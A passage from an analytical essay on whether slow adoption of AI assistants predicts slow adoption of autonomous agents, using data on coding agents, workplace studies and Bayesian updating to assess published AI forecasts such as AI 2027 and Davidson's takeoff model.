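| Firms reporting no effect on employment | 94.6% (early 2024) | 95.7% (winter 2025–26) | Hardly any effect yet |

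Measured by number of users, AI assistants are spreading quickly. Their gain of ten percentage points a year is about what the logistic curve in the earlier example gains in its steepest years, and few technologies have grown that fast within three years of launch. It is therefore a mistake for a forecaster to assume that people have been slow to try assistants.

Small firms are a partial exception. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in AI use among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, while use grew among larger firms. By October, small firms reported more use than in the spring, but more than three quarters still reported none. Many small firms are restaurants, building contractors and shops with little office work for an assistant to do.

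The premise that adoption is slow holds for depth of use. Most workers do not use an assistant every day, most firms have not reorganised around one, and firms report almost no effect on employment. Depth of use matters more to the economy than the number of people who have tried a chatbot. Daily use did grow by about a third in a year, though. If the share of American workers who use generative AI daily keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about half by the end of 2030. If it gains three percentage points a year instead, it will reach that level in about 2038.

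## What happened when agents followed assistants

Software development comes closest to a direct test of whether adoption of AI assistants predicts adoption of autonomous agents. Programmers have had assistants that complete their code since 2021 and agents that can carry out whole tasks since 2025, both for the same work. The test is imperfect, partly because programmers may not have been slow to adopt assistants.

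### GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Code

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs the website where most programmers store and collaborate on code. In June 2021 it released a preview of its code completion tool, GitHub Copilot, and a year later it began selling it for $10 a month. Microsoft reported a million paying subscribers in October 2023, 1.8 million in April 2024 and 4.7 million in January 2026. In July 2025 it said 20 million people had ever used Copilot, including those on a free version.

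Copilot's paying subscribers would equal between a tenth and a fifth of the world's professional programmers, who are estimated to number about 25 to 50 million, and other programmers use rival products. Adoption looks slower when measured against GitHub's 180 million registered developers, of whom less than 3% pay for Copilot, but many of those accounts belong to students, hobbyists or people who no longer write code. Copilot has also had agent features since early 2025, so some recent subscribers may have signed up for those.

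Codex, an agent that OpenAI released in the spring of 2025, edits and runs code on the user's computer or on OpenAI's servers. Its use grew much faster than Copilot's had. (The 2021 model behind the first version of Copilot was also called Codex.)

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Codex |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| Spring | 3 million | Codex |
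| Early June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 21 July | Over 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| End of September | Over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

All these figures come from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported the March figure, and OpenAI announced the 3 million itself. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the June figure at more than six times the February level. The July figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and the September figure from the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

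The rows before and after July are not comparable because OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, documents and other office tasks, that month and has since counted it together with Codex. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 complained in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained what counts as an active user. It also noted that OpenAI kept resetting or lifting its usage limits as the count passed each new million, which encouraged more use. The sevenfold rise from June to September therefore does not mean that seven times as many programmers were using agents.

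Codex use grew in bursts, mostly after OpenAI improved it. Weekly users more than tripled within about a month of the release of a stronger model in early February. In July, the combined count rose from six million to nine million within days of another release. The threshold model predicts this pattern. But the February release came at about the same time as a new desktop app, and the July release came with ChatGPT Work and looser limits, so better models may not explain all of the growth.

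Anthropic's Claude Code went on general release in May 2025. Anthropic reported that the product's *annualised revenue* (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. It had reportedly passed $14 billion by June, before growth slowed. Heavy users pay more, so the fivefold rise from February to June could come from five times as many programmers, or from the same programmers running several agents at once.

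Subscriber counts, weekly users and revenue are not directly comparable, but agents grew so much faster than assistants that the different units cannot explain the gap. Copilot took 16 months from its first sale to reach a million paying subscribers. Codex had over five million weekly users about a year after its release, roughly four million of them developers. A forecast for agents based on Copilot's early growth would have been much too low.

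### Traces of agents in public code

Company figures leave out rival products and include little about what people do with an agent. Researchers can avoid both problems because coding agents, unlike code completion, leave records in the projects they work on. Programmers save their work in *commits*, each of which records a set of changes and who made them. A *pull request* is a proposal to add such changes to a project, which other members can review first.

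Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of agent use. They looked for files that give an agent instructions, such as CLAUDE.md, commits that list an agent as author or co-author, and pull requests with labels or branch names that particular agents use. To check the method, pairs of researchers inspected about 400 each of the files, commits and pull requests. Around 1% or fewer were clearly wrong, and about 3% were doubtful.

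By 21 February 2026, 22% of the projects had visible traces of a coding agent. The true figure is probably higher, because users can turn off the marks agents leave on commits. Only about two thirds of projects with agent instruction files also had commits marked as an agent's work. Robbes and colleagues assumed the same ratio held for other projects that used agents, which gave an upper estimate of 29%.

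An early run of the same search found almost no use of coding agents in 2024. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 15% and 20% of projects used them in autumn 2025, and between 26% and 33% by early April 2026. Adoption rose from almost nothing to about a quarter of projects in little more than a year, which is very fast by the standards of earlier technologies.

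Newer projects use agents far more. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same search to 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and found traces of agents in 72% to 76% of them. Among projects that used agents, 41% of the new ones had traces in more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older ones.

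This resembles electrification, when new factories adopted the new layouts first, but part of the difference probably comes from the sample. It included only projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and ten "stars" (bookmarks from other users). Few people can write that much in a few months, and an agent makes it easier, so new projects that meet these requirements are more likely to use agents. Also, many of the new projects are tools for building or running AI agents, and their developers are unusually likely to use one.

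*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) gives more reason for scepticism. It examined 25,264 pull requests from three agents in 2,361 popular projects between May and July 2025. The typical project had only one or two agent pull requests in those three months. In 42% of projects, fewer than 5% of contributors were involved in an agent's pull request. Most often, a single person reviewed or corrected the agent's work.

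The two sets of results are compatible because Robbes and colleagues mostly measured the adoption rate, while Raida measured intensity among projects that had already adopted. Her data also come from the first months after the agents' release and count only pull requests that the agents opened, so they leave out work that a programmer does with Claude Code on a laptop and submits under his own name. Her finding that smaller projects involve a larger share of their members is partly arithmetic, since one person is a third of a three-person project but only 2.5% of a forty-person project.

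Each study also omits projects that matter for forecasts. Raida left out projects with no agent pull requests, so her figures cannot show how many projects use agents. Robbes and colleagues covered only public projects, but banks and hospitals keep most of their code private.

### Who took up agents at Microsoft

Public code also doesn't show who could have used an agent but didn't. Microsoft has that information about its own staff. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company gave them access to Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that takes instructions in a text window and works through tasks semi-autonomously. The engineers had already had the older Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the study shows directly whether use of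 an earlier tool predicts use of a later one.

The researchers recorded which engineers tried the new tool each week and counted them as retained if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days. They compared engineers within the same division and week to remove the effects of company-wide publicity.

| Engineer's situation | Odds of trying the agent | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same senior manager use it | +216% | +66% |
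| Used the older Copilot on more than 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | 12% to 15% lower |
| Direct manager uses it | +82% | +22% |
| Over a quarter of regular code-review partners use it | +54% | Also higher |
| Opened two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |

Each row compares engineers who had that kind of exposure or activity with engineers who had none. Seniority had a small effect, and years at the company had almost none.

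Engineers who had used Copilot were more likely to try the agent but slightly less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to go back to. The higher rate of trying outweighs the lower rate of staying. Suppose that an engineer who never used Copilot has a 5% chance of trying the agent in a given week and a 50% chance of keeping it. A heavy Copilot user then has about a 9% chance of trying it and a 46% chance of keeping it. In that week, about 4% of heavy Copilot users would become regular users of the agent, compared with 2.5% of engineers who never used Copilot.

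The strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried the agent was whether colleagues used it. On the same assumption, an engineer whose wider group already used the agent would have a 14% chance of trying it. This supports the contagion model. But engineers in one group tend to do similar work, so the agent may have suited them all at about the same time. The researchers could not separate these two explanations. Managers may also have told their teams to use it.

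The study can't show how the older Copilot affected the engineers' speed, because everyone had access to it. It also covers a company that sells AI tools and encourages staff to use them. It does support a modest version of the forecast about who adopts first.

Microsoft had also given some divisions Claude Code. Shortly after the study ended, it told most engineers that their Claude Code licences would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. An index that tracked only Claude Code would have recorded a sharp fall, even though Microsoft's use of agents was rising.

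### How much of the extra code reaches users

Rapid adoption does not by itself change what an industry produces. The best evidence on code completion comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2026), which combines randomised trials at three companies. Among 4,867 developers, those with access to an assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the true effect could be anywhere from about 5% to 45%.

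Agents increase output more than assistants do, at least when output is measured in code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on more than 100,000 developers to compare three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone and hand in the result. Code completion increased weekly commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

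To measure these effects, the researchers matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been about equally active on the same date a year earlier, before most people had the tool. Programmers might adopt an agent just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate its effect, so they required the matched person to be active that week too. They also applied the method to two programming tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

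Much less of the gain reached the end of the process.

| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases, which are versions that developers package for other people to use. This is because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes and put the parts together. The gain also shrank with code completion alone, from 228% more lines of code to 10% more releases.

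Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link idea. They assume that a firm combines output from the previous stage with human effort at each stage, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If the previous stage's output counts for half of the result at a stage, even an unlimited supply of it raises that result by only about 26%.

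The same model gives a reason to expect more from better agents. When a tool helps only with writing lines of code, part of the gain is lost at each of the five later stages before anything reaches a user. An agent that can submit pull requests leaves only two of those stages. If agents learn to review and release software reliably, the stages that now hold back the gains could shrink quickly.

Even the apps that are released may not reach many people. The researchers counted new apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's Chrome extension store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply in two of the four from mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share had almost no users.

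These results cover only public projects and leave out the software that firms write for themselves, which is what most programmers work on. The people studied adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the results do not cover the stronger agents of 2026. The results also exclude programmers whose first release came after they adopted an agent, because the method compares each person with their own earlier output.

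Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. (Merging a pull request means accepting its changes into the project.) The gain did not clearly fade over four months. They did not measure how valuable those changes were.

### METR's trials

The best-known trial of agents suggested that they slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks in total on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, which was mostly an agent in the code editor Cursor. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, but afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

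The result was correct for those developers, at that time, with those tools. Robbes and colleagues note that the agents of early 2025 had limited abilities and that the developers supervised them closely rather than letting them work alone. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI produced.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones were about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no change. METR thought these estimates were too low because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. The trial was therefore missing the tasks for which AI would have helped most, and METR decided to redesign it.

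The 2025 result would have misled a forecaster who assumed that programmers would not adopt a tool that slowed them down. That forecaster would have predicted slow adoption in the year when agent use rose from almost nothing to a quarter of projects. Programmers acted on how useful they believed the agents were, as Griliches thought farmers did, and the agents improved within months. By the follow-up, a research group had trouble finding people willing to work without them.

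### Why software may be a special case

Programming suits agents better than most jobs do because an agent can catch many of its own mistakes by running the program and its tests. An agent drafting a contract has no similar way to check whether a court would enforce it.

Software is also entirely digital, and programmers had already built systems that made it safe to accept work from strangers. They can undo a commit, so a mistake that a reviewer catches does little harm, whereas an insurer has no equivalent for a payment that has already left its account. Pull requests let anyone propose changes without being able to make them. Thousands of volunteers work on open-source projects this way, and agents could use the same procedure when they arrived.

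Software is also less regulated. In most places anyone may write it without a licence, and no regulator approves each change, except in software for aircraft or medical devices. Most programmers therefore don't face the legal steps that would delay an insurer's claims agent.

The people who build coding agents also use them. An engineer at an AI company who finds that an agent fails at some task can often fix the agent that week, whereas a nurse has to report the failure to a supplier. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. In many of the new projects that Robbes and colleagues found, people had used agents to build tools for agents.

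All this makes software a favourable case, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields. Software may also have been the wrong place to look for slow adoption, because programmers, unlike most office workers, were also quick to adopt assistants. Testing whether slow adoption of assistants predicts slow adoption of agents requires a field where people took up assistants slowly and then had agents to choose from. Such fields have had capable agents for only a few months.

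### Agents outside software

*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) gives early data on OpenAI's own staff. It measures use in *tokens*, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Until August 2025, the average employee used less than 10% of their tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. Engineers moved most of their use to Codex by December. The legal, finance and recruiting departments did so only around April 2026, but they switched much faster once they started.

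These departments had no clear advantage in testing or reversing their work, so their rapid switch counts against the idea that only programmers can use agents. But they had free access, colleagues who build the product, and an employer that wanted them to use it, a combination few other firms offer their lawyers.

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) compares OpenAI with its customers.

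| Group | Share of output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | 99.8% |
| Organisations that use OpenAI's products | 63% |
| Individual users | 16.5% |

Among people at outside organisations who used either ChatGPT or Codex, the share who used Codex rose from almost nothing in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026. Token counts can mislead, however. If 17% of the users produce 63% of the tokens through Codex, each of them produces roughly ten times as many tokens there as the average person does in ChatGPT. Most of those tokens are not documents that anyone reads, because an agent generates a lot of intermediate text while it works.

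The 17% is well above the 7% of Microsoft's commercial customers who had a paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seat after nearly three years. But it covers only people who already use OpenAI's products, and many of them are programmers. In June, only about a fifth of Codex users did office work other than programming. Since the previous August, their number had risen 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold among organisations, mainly reflecting how few there had been before.

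OpenAI also estimated how long the tasks people gave Codex would take a person. In May 2026, about 81% of individual users made at least one request that would take more than half an hour, and about 26% made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model made these estimates from a sample of one user in a thousand, and OpenAI calls them directional. They measure what people asked for, not whether Codex did it well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every figure in the underlying research comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

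Customer service looks like a good candidate for AI agents, because firms keep records of past conversations and can measure how many problems an agent solves. At OpenAI, the median customer support employee used 32 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, a larger increase than among engineers. That figure includes both ChatGPT and Codex, and it doesn't measure how many customers got help without a support employee.

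Some firms went directly to customer-facing systems. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. In 2025 Klarna began hiring customer service staff again, after its chief executive conceded that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that agents had allowed it to cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so it has a reason to present the change as a success.

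Klarna's experience suggests that a firm can move quickly to an autonomous system but may find out only afterwards which conversations the system handles badly. A firm that had tested an assistant with its staff first might have learned this at less cost.

By the autumn of 2026, agents had reached many people but were still uncommon in general office work. OpenAI had 35 million weekly agent users, about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week. An unknown number of those agent users were programmers, and some may have used an agent only once that week for a small job. ChatGPT Work had helped raise the count from about five million in less than three months, faster growth than almost any earlier office tool has had, but it had launched too recently to show how many of those people would keep using agents.

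## Forecasting agents from the adoption of assistants

By late 2026, most workers used AI assistants lightly or not at all, while programmers had taken up agents within about a year. These two findings seem to support opposite forecasts. How much each should change a forecast depends on how well it distinguishes between the possible reasons for light use of assistants. A forecaster can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

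### What slow assistants add to a forecast

Take a group of firms that make little use of assistants, and two hypotheses about why. Under the shared-barriers hypothesis, obstacles such as regulation and disorganised records hold assistants back and will hold agents back too. Under the weak-tool hypothesis, assistants are not yet worth their cost to these firms, which will adopt agents once agents are good enough. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule is

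odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × L

The odds are for the weak-tool hypothesis against the shared-barriers hypothesis. The *likelihood ratio*, L, is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50/50 and thinks slow adoption of assistants had an 80% chance of happening under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio, L, is then 1, and the forecaster stays at 50/50. The result would be the same if the chance were 30% under each. Both hypotheses were proposed to explain slow adoption, so it cannot favour one over the other. Anyone who predicts slow adoption of agents from slow adoption of assistants must already believe that the two share barriers. That belief may be right, but it needs separate evidence, such as a regulator's rules or the state of a hospital's records.

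Slow adoption of assistants is evidence against a more optimistic hypothesis, easy adoption, under which the tools are good and the barriers low. Suppose easy adoption, shared barriers and weak tool start with equal weight, and slow adoption of assistants had a 10% chance under easy adoption. Suppose also that the chance of half of firms using agents by some chosen date is 10% under shared barriers, 50% under weak tool and 80% under easy adoption. The forecast is 47% before the evidence. The evidence lowers the probability of easy adoption to 6% and raises the other two to 47% each, so the forecast falls to 33%. People who expected easy adoption should therefore lower their forecasts for agents when they see how lightly firms use assistants.

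### What fast agents add

Fast uptake of agents is more informative because its probability differs between the two main hypotheses. Suppose it is five times as likely under the weak-tool hypothesis as under the shared-barriers hypothesis.

| | Shared barriers | Weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of fast uptake of agents | 12% | 60% |
| The two multiplied | 6% | 30% |
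| Probability after seeing fast uptake | 17% | 83% |
| Chance that half of firms use agents by the chosen date | 10% | 50% |

The fourth row is each figure in the third row divided by their total, 36%. Before the evidence, the forecast was 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%. With the new weights, it is 0.17 × 10% + 0.83 × 50%, or about 43%.

The evidence moved the hypotheses from 50/50 to 17/83 but raised the forecast by only 13 points. Even a forecaster who was certain of the weak-tool hypothesis would give only 50%, because agents might not be good enough by the chosen date. To go higher, the forecaster needs evidence about the agents themselves, for example that using them is already profitable for most firms.

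Many of the same programmers contribute to the growth in Codex users, the revenue of Claude Code and the traces of agents in public code, so once a forecaster has used one of these signs of fast uptake, the others add little. Multiplying a likelihood ratio of five for each would count much of the same evidence three times, giving a combined ratio of 125 and raising the weak-tool hypothesis to 99%.

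The result also depends on assuming that only one of the explanations is true. If assistants are weak and the barriers are also high, better agents will still face the barriers, so fast uptake is as unlikely as under shared barriers alone. If the three cases are equally likely, fast uptake still raises the forecast from 23% to 39%. A forecaster who thinks most firms have both problems should give a lower forecast than one who thinks they have only one.

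### Software and regulated work

Fast uptake of agents was observed in software, so the update to the forecast applies most directly to software teams. In many of these teams, security reviews, old code and managers' habits did not delay agents, even though agents need more access and make larger changes than coding assistants. This suggests that these obstacles were not the main limit on assistants in those teams. The evidence is weaker for banks and hospitals that write their own software, because little of their code is public.

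The same observation is much weaker evidence about whether insurers will let agents settle claims. Programmers face few of the barriers that insurers face, so they would probably have taken up agents quickly whatever is holding insurers back. Suppose the chance of fast uptake among programmers was 50% if barriers are holding insurers back and 60% if weak tools are. L is then 1.2. The probability that weak tools are holding insurers back rises from 50% to 55%, and the probability that half of insurers will use agents by the chosen date rises from 30% to 32%.

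The small rise reflects what the two kinds of work have in common, since an agent that can work for hours on a program without losing track is more likely to manage a long insurance file. The quick switch to agents in OpenAI's own legal and finance departments is somewhat more relevant evidence, but those departments had free access and their employer sells the product. It would be much stronger evidence if insurers let agents pay small claims without a clerk's approval, because the people who control the barriers would have to consent.

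### What published forecasts assume about adoption

Several well-known forecasts of AI's effects do not use data on assistants. Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff", which Open Philanthropy published, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to readily take over all of them. He weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. His simulations give a median of about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

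Davidson's main assumption about adoption is in his definition of "readily". AI can readily do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year by making them a priority. He lists as one of the model's limitations that it leaves out lags between developing and deploying AI. His three-year estimate therefore describes what AI could do if users were determined to adopt it.

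His longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their effects on the world, and notes that either could be faster. Suppose AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033.

| Adoption lag | 20% in use | 100% in use | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years for both | 2040 | 2043 | Three years |
| Three years at first, ten for full automation | 2033 | 2043 | Ten years |
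| Ten years at first, two for full automation | 2035 | 2035 | None |

In the last row, the stronger AI comes into use before firms have finished adopting the weaker one, and also does the weaker one's tasks. Forecasters who apply the adoption lag of assistants to agents are assuming the first row. Davidson treats which row applies as an open question, and raises the possibility that delays get shorter as AI gets more advanced.

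He also argues that poor sales of assistants are a reason to expect a more abrupt change later. If firms have to redesign their work before a tool that automates part of a job is useful, then AI good enough to justify the redesign may be only slightly less capable than AI that can do the whole job.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, does include frictions, but they concern construction. A single imaginary planner decides how much to invest in chips, research and other capital, and pays a penalty for building quickly:

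total cost = new capital + a × (new capital)² ÷ (2 × existing capital)

The parameter a is a length of time. If a is one year, expanding the capital stock by 10% in a year costs 5% more than the capital itself, and doubling it in a year costs 50% more. The formula represents the extra cost of building data centres and factories quickly. Once AI can do a task and there are enough chips to run it, the model's planner uses it without needing approval from institutions such as hospital boards. Epoch AI says it may later add rules that reserve work for lawyers and judges to the model.

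An optional part of GATE resembles the calculation with Bayes' rule. The planner does not know how much human work AI will eventually be able to do, and considers several possible paths that start out identical. Suppose there are three equally likely paths, in which automation levels off at 30% of tasks, levels off at 60%, or continues to 100%. Seeing AI automate 20% of tasks does not change the planner's probabilities, because all three paths pass through that point. Once automation goes beyond 30%, the planner rules out the lowest path and gives the other two 50% each. Slow adoption of assistants is similar to an observation made before the paths divide, which does not show which path AI will follow. However, GATE assumes that full automation is the true outcome, so its planner can never learn that automation has stopped for good.

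In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated how much the American economy would grow if AI did all the work that people can do remotely, which it puts at about 34% of job tasks. The economy would double or grow more than tenfold, depending on how easily remote work can replace other work. Epoch AI assumes wide deployment, and its growth rates of more than 7% or 25% a year also assume that the change takes ten years. If it took forty, the same doubling would add less than 2% a year.

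Together, the three analyses show how large the effects could be and how soon AI might be capable of producing them, but not how long adoption would lag behind capability.

### Forecasts that build in a delay

Other forecasters emphasise the delay. CFG, a European think tank, has published a scenario in which firms take years to build AI into complicated processes, because each use needs customisation, security reviews and staff training. In the scenario, investors then lose patience and stop paying for ever-larger training facilities. They had not done so as of late 2026, but that does not refute the separate prediction of slow integration.

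Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades also assumes that earlier delays will recur. In Newman's summary for Second Thoughts, they predict that there is no quick path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and they expect people to choose to keep human supervisors in charge. That choice matters for any forecast of full autonomy because firms could adopt supervised agents within a few years and still keep supervisors for decades, as airlines have kept pilots.

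Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* falls between these views. It acknowledges that deploying AI systems is hard and takes specialised knowledge, but predicts that most of the difficulties will shrink as models become able to work on longer tasks. People would still carry the legal responsibility, so most workers would come to manage teams of agents. On this view, liability is a barrier to both assistants and agents, while much of the remaining difficulty comes from the weakness of current tools. The paper estimates that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end.

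*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov and colleagues, reports more modest forecasts from executives. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. That cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees, who were surveyed only in the United States, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

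Even 2.25% over three years is well below the 3 to 9 points a year in the *Inference Magazine* forecast. Executives know their own firms well, but they had to judge agents that most of them had never used. They also expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75% in three years. In the British part of the survey, that share had risen by ten points in less than a year. The productivity forecasts can't be checked until the winter of 2028–29, but the adoption forecast already looks too low.

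The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI specialists, economists and other experts, reported in November 2025 that its median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. This implies growth of about 28% a year. The number of workers who use generative AI daily grew by about a third in the year to November 2025, so the forecast roughly extends the recent pace of assistant adoption. The forecast counts an hour spent prompting a chatbot the same as an hour spent supervising ten agents.

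In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate control of risks. In the same announcement it predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, although people often quote the cancellation figure as a prediction that agents will spread slowly. Both forecasts can be right, because companies that start 100 projects and cancel 40 still have 60 more than before. Cancellation can also mean that a company has switched products, as when Microsoft moved its engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. Rising costs and unclear value are signs of a weak tool, but a lack of risk controls could delay better agents too.

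| Forecast | What mainly sets the pace | Does the speed of assistants carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Computing power and better algorithms | No, it allows a willing firm one year |
| *GATE* | Investment in chips, research and other capital | No |
| Inference Magazine | Cost of running AI, and tasks that still need people | In part, through legal responsibility |
| CFG scenario | Customisation, security reviews and training | Yes |
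| Narayanan and Kapoor | Safety, regulation and changes in organisations | Yes |
| Executives' expectations | Plans for their own firms | Largely, though they expect bigger effects than so far |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Experts' judgement | Roughly, since it matches recent growth |

None of these forecasters uses data to estimate how much of the delay in adopting assistants will recur with agents. Most assume that nearly all or nearly none of it will, while *Inference Magazine* assumes something in between. Much of the difference between their conclusions comes from these assumptions.

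### Forecasts that have already fallen due

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the easiest to check because its scenario gives dated figures. Its forecasts up to the end of 2026 are based largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores and use no adoption data, but the scenario does describe adoption. In its account of mid-2025, general agents that order food or manage a budget struggle to win many users, while coding agents begin to change programming. In late 2026, AI takes some jobs, especially from junior programmers, and the US Defense Department buys more AI but integrates it slowly because of its procurement rules.

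In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts and found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It judged its prediction about general agents and coding agents correct. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, above the forecast of $18 billion, but AI was speeding up research less than predicted. By the middle of 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

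The scenario predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion by the end of 2026. A securities filing that Fortune reported in November put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, which is $68 billion a year. Customers have therefore spent at least as much as this scenario of very fast progress predicted. The research speed-up has lagged behind. The forecasters expected AI to make algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Their mid-2026 update cites a private estimate that AI had made research staff 1.7 times as productive, which would speed up research by less because experiments also take time.

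Other people's forecasts for 2025 went wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses AI Digest's survey of predictions for the year. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, respondents predicted a top score of 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%, as AI Futures Project reports. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Customers therefore paid more for a given level of ability, as measured by that test, than forecasters had expected. This is evidence against a long delay between capability and purchase, at least for the programmers who provided much of the revenue.

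### Adoption inside AI companies

The figures for seats, firms and workers all describe *broad deployment*, the spread of AI through the economy. *Narrow deployment* is the use of AI by a few organisations for a particular purpose, above all by AI companies for their own research. The argument that narrow deployment could matter most is that few people do this research, so agents would need to reach only a small group. If agents make a few thousand researchers much faster, those researchers will build better agents sooner, which will speed them up again. This loop doesn't depend on other businesses, such as insurers, buying AI.

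In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a strong new model in January 2027, which it keeps training every day and reserves for its own research. By March it is running 200,000 copies of the next model. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes a data centre full of superintelligent AI in an otherwise unchanged world. Alexander writes that consumers might not have very good AI products then, because the companies would rather spend their computing power on research than on new releases. Adoption statistics for the whole economy could therefore look ordinary until shortly before the largest changes.

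The main objection is that research also depends on experiments. Inference Magazine argues that computing power for experiments limits AI companies more than staff do. It quotes a Google Gemini researcher who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. Chips that run AI researchers cannot run experiments at the same time. The magazine concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's.

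Alexander replies that better researchers get more out of the same chips. He says about half of the progress in AI since 2020 came from better algorithms. He roughly estimates that if algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI progress would speed up about fivefold, even with the same supply of chips. The scenario's team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". Those small gains would then compound.

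The extreme form of the objection has not held up. AI companies do run agents on a large scale, and OpenAI's research organisation used more agent work than human work in August 2026. The milder form remains convincing, and the scenario incorporates it. Its 200,000 copies do as much work as 50,000 of the best programmers running at 30 times human speed, yet overall progress becomes only four times as fast. Such a figure could arise if writing code took three quarters of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments took the rest, because even instant coding would then make the project only four times as fast.

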